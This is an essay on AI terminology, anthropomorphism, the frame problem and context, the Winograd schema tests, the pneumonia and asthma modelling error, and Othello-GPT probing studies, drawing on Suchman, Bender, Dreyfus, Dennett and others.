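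The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2023) asks in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* how people came to treat AI as a single thing despite their disagreements about it. Her answer draws on what the philosopher Helen Verran calls a "hardening of the categories". People who argue over whether AI will cure diseases or destroy jobs all assume that AI is one thing that might do either. This shared assumption lets investors put money into AI. Critics also strengthen the category if they attack "AI" without questioning whether it is one thing. Suchman accepts that the techniques exist, and she wants scholars to study particular ones, where people use them and with what effects.

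In a passage that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, Suchman attributes the success of the term "AI" to "strategic vagueness". The term seems to refer to something specific but is hard to define, and people who are unsure what it refers to tend to assume that somebody else knows. She defines "AI" as a label for the currently dominant techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets by adjusting parameters in response to feedback.

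Her advice is sound for practical questions. If an office wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the cause could be a typed-in rule, a weighted sum or a language model that misread a letter, and each needs a different remedy. Her definition, though, shows how hard it is to find neutral words. It fits the lender's weighted sum but describes the addition network poorly, because "extracting correlations" leaves out the procedure that the network ended up with.

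"Intelligence" also has no agreed definition. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) cites a survey that discusses more than 70. Bender adds that the idea of intelligence as a single number has its roots in race science. These are good reasons to avoid the word, but poor reasons to say that a system is not intelligent, since that claim depends on the same undefined term. LaCroix and colleagues come close to making it when they write that artificial intelligence as now advertised does not exist.

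### Selling, hidden work and blame

Bender cares less about whether the term is accurate than about how people use it, including to sell products. Her article puts worldwide investment in AI in 2024 at $252.3 billion. Chatbots impress people, and in her view the shared label lets salespeople use that impression to sell products that work quite differently, such as software marketed as predicting crime from a photograph of a face.

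The label also hides the work people do. Bender cites a 2020 industry estimate that preparing data takes about 80% of the effort in making a machine learning product. Much of this is piecework at very low wages, and some is unpaid, as when websites make visitors label pictures to prove that they are human. Other workers help run systems that customers believe are automatic. Bender's examples include Amazon's "just walk out" shops, where workers in India handled payments, and driverless cars that people operate remotely when necessary.

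These two kinds of hidden work have different implications for what machines can do. If a worker in India adds up the shopping, the machine does not, and the advertisement was false. But if workers labeled the pictures from which a model learned to recognize tumors, the model may still recognize tumors without their help. Whether those workers were paid fairly is a question of justice, separate from the model's accuracy, which someone has to measure.

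The third use of the term is to shift blame. Bender draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 gave four reasons why computers make it hard to hold anyone responsible: many people contribute to a system, software licenses deny liability, people accept bugs as normal, and the computer is easy to blame. The word "decided" makes this worse because, as Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out, responsibility looks less clear if "the system decided" than if a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations.

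Bender gives an example from Albania, where Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in September 2025 that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public contracts, with the aim of preventing corruption. Bender argues that either these decisions follow mechanically from fixed criteria, in which case a simple program could make them, or they require judgment, in which case elected politicians are shirking a duty. She thinks the second is far more likely.

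Bender's argument about accountability does not depend on how well the chatbot reasons, because a minister who handed every decision to a brilliant but unelected adviser would be shirking in the same way. A reader can therefore accept her argument and still think that language models reason.

### The ELIZA effect

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, published a program called ELIZA in 1966 that conversed by following a short set of rules. One rule swapped "I" and "you" and added a stock phrase, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Another looked for the word "everybody" and could answer "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Its best-known version played the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's remarks into questions, so it needed almost no knowledge of the world.

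Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw ELIZA's rules would realize that the program understood nothing. Yet his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and some psychologists hoped to offer it to patients. The tendency to attribute understanding to a computer because it produces fluent language is now called the ELIZA effect.

Bender explains the effect by how people make sense of language. Listeners work out what a speaker must have been trying to say from the words and from what they think the speaker knows, believes and assumes they know. Understanding a sentence therefore means imagining a mind behind it, and readers do this by reflex even when a program wrote the text. Chat windows, the pronoun "I" and calling the product intelligent all encourage this reflex.

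The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply that users of the early chatbot ELIZA soon notice its tricks and lose the impression of talking to someone, whereas with a current chatbot that impression survives long exchanges. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) answer that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that better performance might only make the illusion stronger.

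Both sides have a point. The ELIZA effect shows that feeling understood by a program is very weak evidence that it understands, but it doesn't show whether a particular program does. McDermott's test is easy to apply to ELIZA, because a person can read its rules in an afternoon and see that none of them represents a family, a quarrel or anything else the user talks about. A large language model has no such list of rules to read, so researchers need experiments on its behavior and internal activity.

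### One word with two meanings

A word is polysemous if it has several related meanings, as "mouth" does for faces and rivers. Most polysemy is harmless, but LaCroix and colleagues call it strategic when a speaker gains from one meaning while remaining able to deny it and retreat to another. They call this practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting". It does not require an intention to deceive. A researcher may sincerely mean the narrow technical sense, but LaCroix and colleagues still hold the researcher responsible if outsiders will predictably hear the everyday sense. They do not consider quotation marks or a footnote a sufficient excuse.

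"Hallucination" has had several technical meanings. In everyday and medical use, it means seeming to perceive something that is not there. By 1982, researchers in text processing used it for a complete misreading of a text with no sign that anything was wrong, and thought it might be better for a system to produce nothing. In image processing, in 1985 and again in 1999, it was a term of praise for output that was literally false but sometimes useful. Today it mostly refers to false statements by language models, such as a reference to a book that does not exist.

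"Hallucination" regains its everyday meaning in headlines. LaCroix and colleagues quote one from 2025 in which the head of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that AI models hallucinate less than humans. In the technical sense this is a checkable claim about error rates, but in the everyday sense it describes a mind that usually perceives the world correctly and sometimes fails to. A language model has no perception that could fail in this way, and it calculates probabilities for the tokens of a fictitious title by the same operations as for a real one. If a critic objects to the suggestion of a mind, the speaker can reply that "hallucination" is just the technical term for an error.

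Freire and colleagues list several replacements for "hallucination". "Mirage" implies that the user, rather than the machine, is under an illusion. "Confabulation", which psychologists use for false memories that a patient sincerely reports, keeps the comparison with a mind. "Bullshit", in the philosophical sense, is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Freire and colleagues note that each term carries its own assumptions. "Bullshit", for example, suggests that nothing inside a model distinguishes true statements from false ones, a claim that only experiments can test.

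The same analysis applies to critics' own vocabulary. Making Science Public's *AI literacy and the case for polysemy awareness* (2026) remarks that critical studies of AI also depend on words with many contested meanings, such as "understanding" and "bias". "Statistics" is another such word. In everyday use it suggests tallies and averages, but its technical sense covers any function fitted to data, including the network that adds by rotating angles. A critic can say "just statistics" to suggest that a model merely counts words and, when challenged, retreat to the undisputed fact that it outputs probabilities. The phrase then begs the question, as "UNDERSTAND" did, because "just" implies a limit that nobody has demonstrated. Ashruf's proposed name, "adaptive statistical pattern engine", has a milder form of this fault.

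"Learning" is easier to defend. Bender objects that the word supports a bad inference: if machines learn from data, and their learning is to be as general as ours, then everything in human experience must be expressible as data. People can avoid that mistake without giving up the word. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, go further. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, they count learning, along with thinking and deciding, among the human actions that nobody should attribute to these systems. But when biologists say that sea slugs learn, they mean only that experience changes how the animals respond.

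Comparing programs with animals has also been productive. LaCroix and colleagues, who accept that some metaphors help science, describe how psychologists' work on reward influenced a method used in computer programs. The program predicts future rewards and corrects each prediction according to its error. Neuroscientists later used this method to explain the activity of certain dopamine-releasing brain cells. Researchers in both fields used the words "reward" and "learning" without supposing the program was an animal. LaCroix and colleagues think such language did little harm while it circulated among experts, until roughly the 1990s, but became misleading when the public began to hear it.

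### How often researchers write this way, and what it does to readers

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common human-like descriptions are in research. They did not count words from a list. They used a method that Myra Cheng and colleagues had introduced in *AnthroScore* (2024), which hides the name of the system in a sentence and asks a language model called RoBERTa to fill the gap. The score is

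log( P("he" or "she") / P("it") )

In the sentence "The model learns to translate", RoBERTa might give "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.06 in place of "the model", and give "it" 0.03. The score would then be log 2, or about 0.69. These figures are invented. Any sentence that scores above zero is classed as human-like, and Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract if it contained at least one such sentence.

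| Abstracts | Period | Share at start | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational linguistics (41,836) | 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |
| Computer science (158,847) | January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Those computer science abstracts that mention large language models | January 2023 to December 2024 | over 40% | 48% |

The paper's text gives the computer science percentages, but its graph of the same data stops at 30%, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact levels. Within computational linguistics, papers on interpreting models, ethics and dialogue had the highest rates of describing these systems in human terms, and papers on subjects such as syntax had the lowest.

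It is less clear what the method detects. "Learn" was the most common verb in the 2024 study's high-scoring sentences, so part of the count is the standard technical term for fitting parameters. Abstracts with more sentences about models also have more chances to qualify. The scores describe how researchers write, but they don't show whether this wording leads researchers or their readers to believe anything false. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) grants that researchers will probably understand the metaphor when they read that a model "answers" a question.

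Ibrahim and Cheng worry more about habits of thought than about words. For example, models usually process text as word-like tokens, which seem natural to people but make the models sensitive to spelling errors. Models that read raw bytes, the small units in which computers store text, have shown promise in avoiding this problem. But Ibrahim and Cheng credit human comparisons with major advances, including training models to follow instructions, and they want researchers to use both these comparisons and alternatives to them.

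Evidence of how these words affect readers is more limited and more mixed than the confident tone of the debate suggests. Bender and Inie mention research in which people associated higher competence with "artificial intelligence" than with "decision support systems", "sophisticated statistical models" or even "machine learning". This directly supports the critics, because the label alone made the difference. Freire and colleagues cite Petersen and Almor's finding that describing a system as an agent or as an instrument affects how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its makers.

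Not every human-like description of a chatbot seems to increase trust in it. Freire and colleagues report a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming that was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plan in advance. Participants who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice. Those who credited it with more feeling were slightly less likely to accept it, and belief that it was conscious had no positive association with accepting it. The descriptions that matter for trust therefore seem to be those about competence. The study did not test whether these beliefs caused people to follow the advice. People may also credit a chatbot with knowledge because its advice has been good.

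Too much trust in an AI system can do damage. Freire and colleagues describe three preregistered experiments in which Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 participants an adapted version of a test whose puzzles have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the experimenters controlled whether its advice was right. Good advice improved participants' scores, while bad advice lowered them below those of people with no assistant. Consulting the assistant also raised participants' confidence, even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave did not vary how they described the assistant, so the experiments don't show whether a plainer name would have made people more careful.

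### What the critics would write instead

In March 2022 the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown University's law school stopped using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work. Its director, Emily Tucker (2022), in *Artifice and Intelligence*, gave four rules for replacing them:

1. Be as specific as possible about what the technology is and how it works.
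2. Say so if a company's or government's secrecy prevents you from understanding it.
3. Name the companies that make and spread the product.
4. Attribute actions to the people who build and use the technology, never to the technology.

Tucker rewrites, for example, the sentence "states use AI to verify the identities of people applying for unemployment benefits". In her version, states contract with a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon Rekognition, an algorithm that matches faces. If the companies kept its error rate secret, the second rule would require the writer to say so. The new sentence is longer but more useful, because readers now know whom to complain to and can ask how often the program confuses two faces.

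Tucker's fourth rule is harder to follow. A person who plays chess badly can write a program that beats a champion. The rule forbids saying that the program chose the winning move, but it would be false to say that the programmer chose it. Freire and colleagues recall the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is often practical to predict such a program's moves by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen. Dennett treats this as a method of prediction that implies nothing about what the program really is.

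Tucker also suggests replacing "machine learning" with "machine training", because training is something a person does with a machine. Ashruf's word, "calibration", suits a bathroom scale and perhaps the lender's weighted sum. But people who calibrate an instrument already know how it works, whereas nobody specified that the addition network should use angles.

Inie, Zukerman and Bender argued for new terms in a 2026 article in the journal *First Monday*, subtitled "From wishful mnemonics to accurate nomenclature". Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, took up the idea and decided to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools", as a reminder that companies sell them for profit. Bender and Inie set out the main proposals in their essay for general readers. They advise against wording that implies a system thinks ("recognizes"), presents it as the one acting ("ChatGPT helps the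 students") or treats it as a partner in conversation ("it told me"). They recommend describing what people use a system to do, often with its input and output, and saying what it is "good for" instead of "good at".

Their advice would improve much journalism. A reader learns more from "Lawyers use the program to turn contracts into one-page summaries" than from "the AI understands contracts". But we still have to ask what the program is able to do, because it is useful for this only if its summaries are usually right, including those of contracts unlike any in its training data.

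Freire and colleagues suggest replacing "the system knows the answer" with "the system's output contains that answer", which has the same problem. Suppose two programs are asked for 47 × 36, and both print 1,692. One has stored only that line of a multiplication table, while the other multiplies. Both outputs contain the answer, but if the question changes to 47 × 37, only the second program prints 1,739. A writer who declines to say that the second program "knows how to multiply" still needs some way to say that its answer changes correctly when the question does.

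## Can calculation take account of context?

A program that multiplies has to respond only to the two numbers in its input, while a person making tea has to respond to whatever turns out to matter, such as a crack in the cup. From the 1960s on, several philosophers and social scientists argued that computers could not respond to context in this way, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. Most of them were thinking of programs with hand-written rules, and only some of their arguments apply to learned models.

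### The robot, the battery and the bomb

The difficulty first appeared as a problem in logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were looking for formulas from which a program could deduce the effects of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example in which a program has two formulas: painting an object gives it a new color, and moving an object gives it a new position. Someone paints an object blue and then carries it into the garden. The program can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its color.

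The programmer therefore has to add that moving an object does not change its color and that painting it does not change its position. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra formulas. A household robot with 200 actions and 500 properties would need nearly 100,000 statements about what its actions do not change.

Logicians have largely solved this version of the frame problem by finding ways to state a general rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Philosophers also use the name for the broader, still open question of how a system can pick out the information relevant to its task without checking everything it has stored.

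Dennett illustrates this in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room, along with a time bomb. The first robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery and brings the bomb with it. Its memory included the bomb's position on the wagon, but it had not worked out that pulling the wagon would also move the bomb. A second robot is built to deduce the side effects of its plans, and its bomb goes off just after it has proved that pulling the wagon will not change the color of the walls. A third robot also labels each side effect as relevant or irrelevant, and its bomb explodes while it is still outside the room, labeling thousands of irrelevant ones.

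The third robot fails because it has to consider each fact in order to ignore it. Updating only what the action was meant to change would be a shortcut, but it would leave errors in the robot's records. If the robot takes a cup from a cupboard and there is a spoon in the cup, the records will still place the spoon in the cupboard. The designers also cannot simply mark some facts as relevant, because relevance depends on the task. Taking out the cup means that the robot can now fill it, which matters if it is making tea, and that the shelf is clear, which matters if it is cleaning the cupboard.

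Dennett thinks there must be some way to ignore irrelevant possibilities, because people get themselves a midnight snack without considering whether opening the refrigerator will cause a nuclear disaster. He does not conclude that machines cannot think, and he believes psychologists and philosophers have as much to explain as engineers do. He also suggests that we judge whether an agent is intelligent by asking what it would have done if someone had told it that the turkey was poisoned, or that the knife was too fragile to spread mayonnaise. This is in effect a test of context-sensitive reasoning, and we can apply it to any system, however it works.

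### Know-how that nobody can list

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who criticized AI research from 1965 on, was more pessimistic. He argues in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) that people rely mainly on skill, not on a store of facts. In a familiar kind of room, we ignore the dust unless we are janitors and the windows unless it is hot. In a seventeenth-century nobleman's drawing room, we might know plenty of facts about the furniture and still not know how to behave.

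He supports this with a regress argument. To select the relevant facts, a program must recognize what kind of situation it is in. To recognize the situation, it must select the relevant features, which depend on some wider situation, and so on. Marvin Minsky of MIT proposed storing a "frame" for each typical situation, such as a birthday party, with a list of the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus (2007) replies in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that the program would then need another frame to recognize which frame applies.

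The lists would also be incomplete. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its record and the jockey. But occasionally the result depends on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner, and an experienced bettor who hears of such a thing sees that it matters.

These arguments were aimed at rules and stored facts. Dreyfus welcomed neural networks because they map situations to responses without anyone writing a theory of the subject. Critics who cite him as showing that statistical learning cannot handle context therefore miss part of his view. He did object that networks must generalize from their training examples to new cases of the same type, and that the examples alone do not determine what counts as the same type.

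*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) illustrates this with a story about an army network that learned to detect tanks among trees. The network did well even on pictures that the researchers had held back from training, but it failed on a new set. The pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The article calls this a legend, although Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year tells it as fact. Real networks have certainly learned shortcuts of this kind.

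Dreyfus and Dreyfus add that two networks may agree on every training case but give completely different answers to new ones. They conclude that a network would need the size and structure of a human brain, and a human upbringing, to generalize as people do. By 2007 Dreyfus was arguing that a machine would need a model of a body with needs, pleasures and pains like ours, and that nobody had a chance of building one.

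Large language models have weakened that conclusion. They have no such bodies, yet they often extend what they learned from text in ways that people find sensible. For example, a chatbot asked to "clean this up" will do different things to a letter and to a table of figures. Nobody has to give it a frame for each case. It infers the frame from context, just as a model trained on several games must infer from the moves which game's rules apply. Language models can probably do this because people with bodies and needs wrote the training text, and what mattered to them influenced what they wrote. However, Dreyfus was right that good answers to familiar cases do not guarantee good answers to new ones.

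### What the photocopier could not detect

Suchman (1985) raised a different problem, about the information that reaches a machine. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the thesis behind her influential 1987 book, she studied people using a large photocopier with a computerized help system. The system matched each action to a stored plan and displayed the next instruction. She wrote out the sessions in columns, separating what the machine could detect from what it could not.

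Two users wanted four copies of a document with several pages. The copier was designed to take all the pages at once, but they loaded only the first and pressed Start, as they would have on an older copier. After the copies came out, one user asked, "So it made four of the first?" Anybody who knew the machine would have noticed the misunderstanding, but the machine could not detect speech. Its sensors detected only that someone had loaded a document and copied it, and the display showed that the copies were ready.

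The user took this as confirmation and put in the second page. The stored plan still required an empty tray, so the display showed an instruction to remove the original. She thought she had already done that, so she waited for the machine to continue, but it would not do so until she emptied the tray.

Suchman concludes that people use plans without being governed by them. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, steers by the wind, waves and stars, and can point to the destination at any time but cannot describe the course. She thinks all action is fundamentally like this, even that of a European navigator with a charted route. In a passage from her 1987 book, quoted in *planer og situert handling* (Svein, 2023), she says that plans no more control actions than a map controls a traveler's movements.

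Suchman's criticism of the stored plan does not apply to a chatbot, which has no such plan. If a current chatbot received the user's question as text, it would probably explain that all the pages go in together. But her point about access still applies, because the copier never received the question. Suchman notes that a designer could add a test for this mistake, such as checking whether there is more than one page. However, designers can only add tests for mistakes they expect. A microphone would cover many more cases, but someone would have to think of installing it.

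### Co-text and situation

Durt's *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* builds on the distinction between co-text (the surrounding words) and the situation in which people use words. Following the linguist John Lyons, Durt counts both as parts of the context. The sentence "This is a very insightful paper" can be sincere praise or sarcasm, and the surrounding words may not show which.

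Attention makes a word's vector depend on the surrounding text, but it can draw only on tokens in the input. The model's parameters can supply general knowledge, such as the fact that reviewers are sometimes sarcastic, but not the fact that this reviewer rolled her eyes as she spoke.

Durt thinks that cameras and motors would make no fundamental difference, because they would only give the model more data to relate to other data. The same argument seems to count against brains, which also receive only nerve signals. Durt could reply that people and things already mean something to a baby before it learns any words. That may be true, but it concerns what understanding is. A camera pointed at the reviewer's face could still make a great difference to whether a system's conclusions change when the situation changes.

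Durt asks a more useful question, which is how far co-text can make up for missing context. Durt suggests that it can do so remarkably well, because people produced the text while dealing with real situations. Durt also observes that relevance seems to cause language models little trouble, though it has long been a problem for hand-written rules. In Durt's view, however, the patterns the models use become meaningful only when people interpret them.

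### Who feared violence?

In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd published a pair of sentences that became a standard example of how understanding language depends on knowledge of the world. With police and protesters in place of his city councilmen and demonstrators, they are:

- The police refused the protesters a permit because they feared violence.
- The police refused the protesters a permit because they advocated violence.

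Most readers take "they" to mean the police in the first sentence and the protesters in the second, though grammar allows either reading in each. Readers rely on knowing that officials might refuse a permit because they fear violence, or because the group requesting it advocates violence.

The model can combine "they" with the verb only once it reaches the verb, as with "it" and "easy" in the sentence about the student's class. Suppose that, ignoring the other words, the attention score at "feared" is 2 for "police" and 1 for "protesters", which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. At "advocated", the same parameters might give scores of 1 and 2, which reverses the weights. These scores are invented, and a real model spreads the computation over many layers, but they show how changing one word can change which group the model gives more weight.

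Suppose that the protesters had received threats and had privately asked the police to turn down their application. Then "they" in "they feared violence" might well refer to the protesters. Someone who knew about the request could read the sentence that way, but a model or a person with only the sentence would have no reason to. If somebody adds the request to the input, the model can take it into account.

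Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of such pairs in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). They expected word statistics to help little, because the two sentences in each pair share nearly all their words but have opposite answers. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% right, not far above chance. But in *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that the language model RoBERTa, after further training on a large collection of similar sentences, scored about 90% on a standard set of 273 problems, close to human performance.

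This was weaker evidence of common sense than the test's designers had hoped, because a program could solve some of the sentences by word association alone. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program can choose the roof because "roof" and "repaired" often occur together.

Scoring the sentences one at a time also made programs look better than they were. A program that always picks the police gets one of Winograd's two sentences right without responding to the verb. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar and colleagues gave credit only if a model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 50% to 25%. By this standard, popular language models of the time did no better than chance unless they had been trained on similar sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), which Davis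 and Morgenstern themselves co-wrote, concluded that programs had beaten the test without showing the common sense it was supposed to measure.

These results do not show that later models use the same shortcuts. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can combine co-text with general knowledge, because the sentences are written so that a stranger can solve them.

### Implied meaning and changing relevance

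Much of what people communicate is never stated. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the answer is "I wore gloves", the answer means no. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2023), Ruis and colleagues tested whether models could tell if such answers meant yes or no. Most kinds of models did little better than chance, but some of those trained to follow instructions did much better. GPT-4 matched the human average of about 86% when prompted to reason before answering. A system that works only with text can therefore infer implied meaning, at least when general knowledge is enough to work it out.

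*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tests 13 models or model versions on a task based on the frame problem. Each model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including a broken-down car, an apartment building in danger of collapse, train delays and mimosa in bloom. It must direct a visitor to the library and explain which facts matter. Then a path closes, and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum.

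The second request is the most interesting part because it makes the previously irrelevant train delays relevant. In Dennett's terms, the guide has to change its plan after learning something new. Several commercial models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in use in 2025, consistently scored high over five attempts each. The freely downloadable models varied more, but they were very small, with about one to four billion parameters.

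This counts against the idea that language models can't sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones, but the evidence is weak because Oka used a single scenario and her own scoring scale. The task also leaves out the hardest part of the frame problem, because the prompt lists all the facts the guide has to sort, whereas Dreyfus's bettor has to recognize that an allergy matters without being given such a list.

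One way to test how a model handles missing context is to leave out a fact that decides the answer. Suppose a visitor asks the way to the library at ten in the evening. If the input includes the time, a model can use general knowledge to warn that the library may be closed. Without it, the model cannot calculate what time it is, but it can still respond sensibly by asking when the visitor plans to go or suggesting that they check the opening hours.

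### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, directly criticized learned models. His 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes reckoning from judgment. The abstract of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment* describes reckoning as the calculating kind of rationality that computers excel at, and includes in it both "first-wave" AI, built from hand-written rules, and "second-wave" AI, such as deep learning. The book describes judgment as dispassionate deliberation that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and is appropriate to the situation.

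Smith does not think faster computers will turn calculation into judgment. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes him as saying that neither deep learning nor any approach yet proposed "will lead to genuine intelligence". According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he thinks the barrier is how algorithms engage with the world. A doctor with judgment treats a medical record as a description of a patient and cares whether it is right. If the record lists the patient as recovering but the patient is turning blue, the doctor stops trusting the record.

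It is hard to test whether a system cares about anything. A program can compare its predictions with what later happens and raise an alarm when they differ, but Smith could say the concern belongs to the people who built it. His distinction also sets no clear limit on what reckoning can achieve, since he accepts that it can be sophisticated. But it raises the practical question of who will notice when the records are misleading.

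### How asthma came to look protective

In the 1990s researchers fitted several models to hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the project. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

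The error came about as follows:

1. Doctors knew the danger, so they usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.
2. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.
3. The data for the models included asthma and whether the patient died, but not the treatment in between.
4. The fitting program reduced its error by associating asthma with survival.
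5. A hospital that used the result to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that was keeping these patients alive.

The critics' point about context clearly holds here. The prediction fitted the records but was dangerous as advice, as with the drug that doctors gave mainly to severe cases. More data of the same kind would only have made the false conclusion look more certain.

Would it have helped to tell the model about the treatment? These invented figures show how many patients died:

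| Patients | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 10 of 200 (5%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 14 of 220 (6.4%) |
| Without asthma | 3 of 100 (3%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 93 of 1,000 (9.3%) |

A model given only the last column associates asthma with lower risk. A model also given the treatment can compare patients who had the same care, and in that comparison asthma raises the risk both with and without intensive care. To decide whom to send home, the hospital needs the risk without intensive care, which is 20% for patients with asthma and 10% for other patients.

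The correction depends on the 20 asthma patients who had ordinary care. With so few cases, the true risk could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, by a standard calculation. If doctors had sent every asthma patient to intensive care, there would be no such cases, and the model would need an assumption, for example that asthma multiplies the risk by the same factor under both kinds of care. In the table, that factor is 5/3 under intensive care, which would give an estimate of about 17% under ordinary care. The records alone could not show whether the assumption was true. Doctors may also have chosen intensive care because of signs that nobody wrote down, such as how ill a patient looked.

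In practice, people made the correction. The researchers decided against using the neural network, even though it was the most accurate model, because it might have contained similar errors that nobody could see. The model in the 2015 paper shows each input's contribution as a graph, so a doctor can spot the asthma effect and remove it. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with a history of chest pain, probably for a similar reason.

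A current language model could do part of the doctors' job. If its input included the death rates and a note that asthma patients went straight to intensive care, it could explain why the rates were misleading, though it would still lack figures for asthma patients under ordinary care. Without the note, it might raise the possibility of a problem based on general medical knowledge. The pneumonia case would be a poor test because it is well known, and the explanation is probably in the model's training data. A fairer test would use records from a hospital with an unusual practice that nobody has written about.

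## Does a model trained on sequences represent what the sequences describe?

The pneumonia models received only patients' records. A model trained on such records might still infer facts that they imply but don't state. This is hard to check with hospital records, because nobody knows all the facts behind them. It is much easier with a board game, because anyone who knows the rules can work out where each piece is from a list of moves, even though the list never shows the board.

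A model trained on such lists might learn only surface statistics, such as which moves tend to follow which, without representing the board. Alternatively, it might learn a world model. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) adopts a definition of a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. In a game, the hidden state is the current board. Richens and colleagues used "world model" differently, to mean the probabilities of what happens after each action. A model can represent a board without being good at planning moves.

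### Reading a model's activity and changing it

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a fact from a larger model's internal activity. Suppose they want to know whether a game model represents the state of square C4, which can be black, white or empty. They run the model on thousands of games, stop each game at some move, and record the vector in one of the model's layers together with the actual state of C4. They train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each possible state and picks the state with the highest sum.

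If the probe does well, the information is present in the activity, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a mechanic can estimate a car's speed from the engine's noise, even though the noise doesn't make the car move. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn the task itself. Such a probe could work out the board from traces of the moves, and its accuracy would then reflect its own ability rather than what the model represents.

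An intervention can settle both doubts. Researchers change the model's internal activity and check whether its output changes as they predicted. Suppose they alter the activity so that the probe reads C4 as black instead of white. If the model then predicts moves that would be legal with a black disc there, it was using that information. The researchers who disabled parts of the addition network used the same logic. Van Duijn and colleagues consider interventions the strongest evidence for claims about what a model represents, but also the scarcest, because they require access to the model's parameters.

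### A board that the training data never showed

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. A move can therefore change squares far from where the new disc is placed.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with one arbitrary token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the data showed that C5 lies next to D5, that discs change color, or that there is a board.

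On games it had not been trained on, the model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible openings. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on unseen games was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the board. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, while probes with an extra layer of units got as little as 1.7% wrong. On a network with random parameters, the probes with the extra layer got about 26% wrong, hardly better than linear ones, so the extra layer had not simply learned the rules of Othello. Probe scores still need careful interpretation. A probe that always answers "empty" gets 47% wrong, so the 26% error rate shows that even an untrained network retains some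 information about the board.

The opening of a game shows how the intervention worked. The board starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White can now play C4, C6 or E6. Suppose researchers change the model's activity so that the probe still reads D5 as white. On that board C6 would be illegal, while B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. No real game can lead to this board, because every move must change the color of at least one disc.

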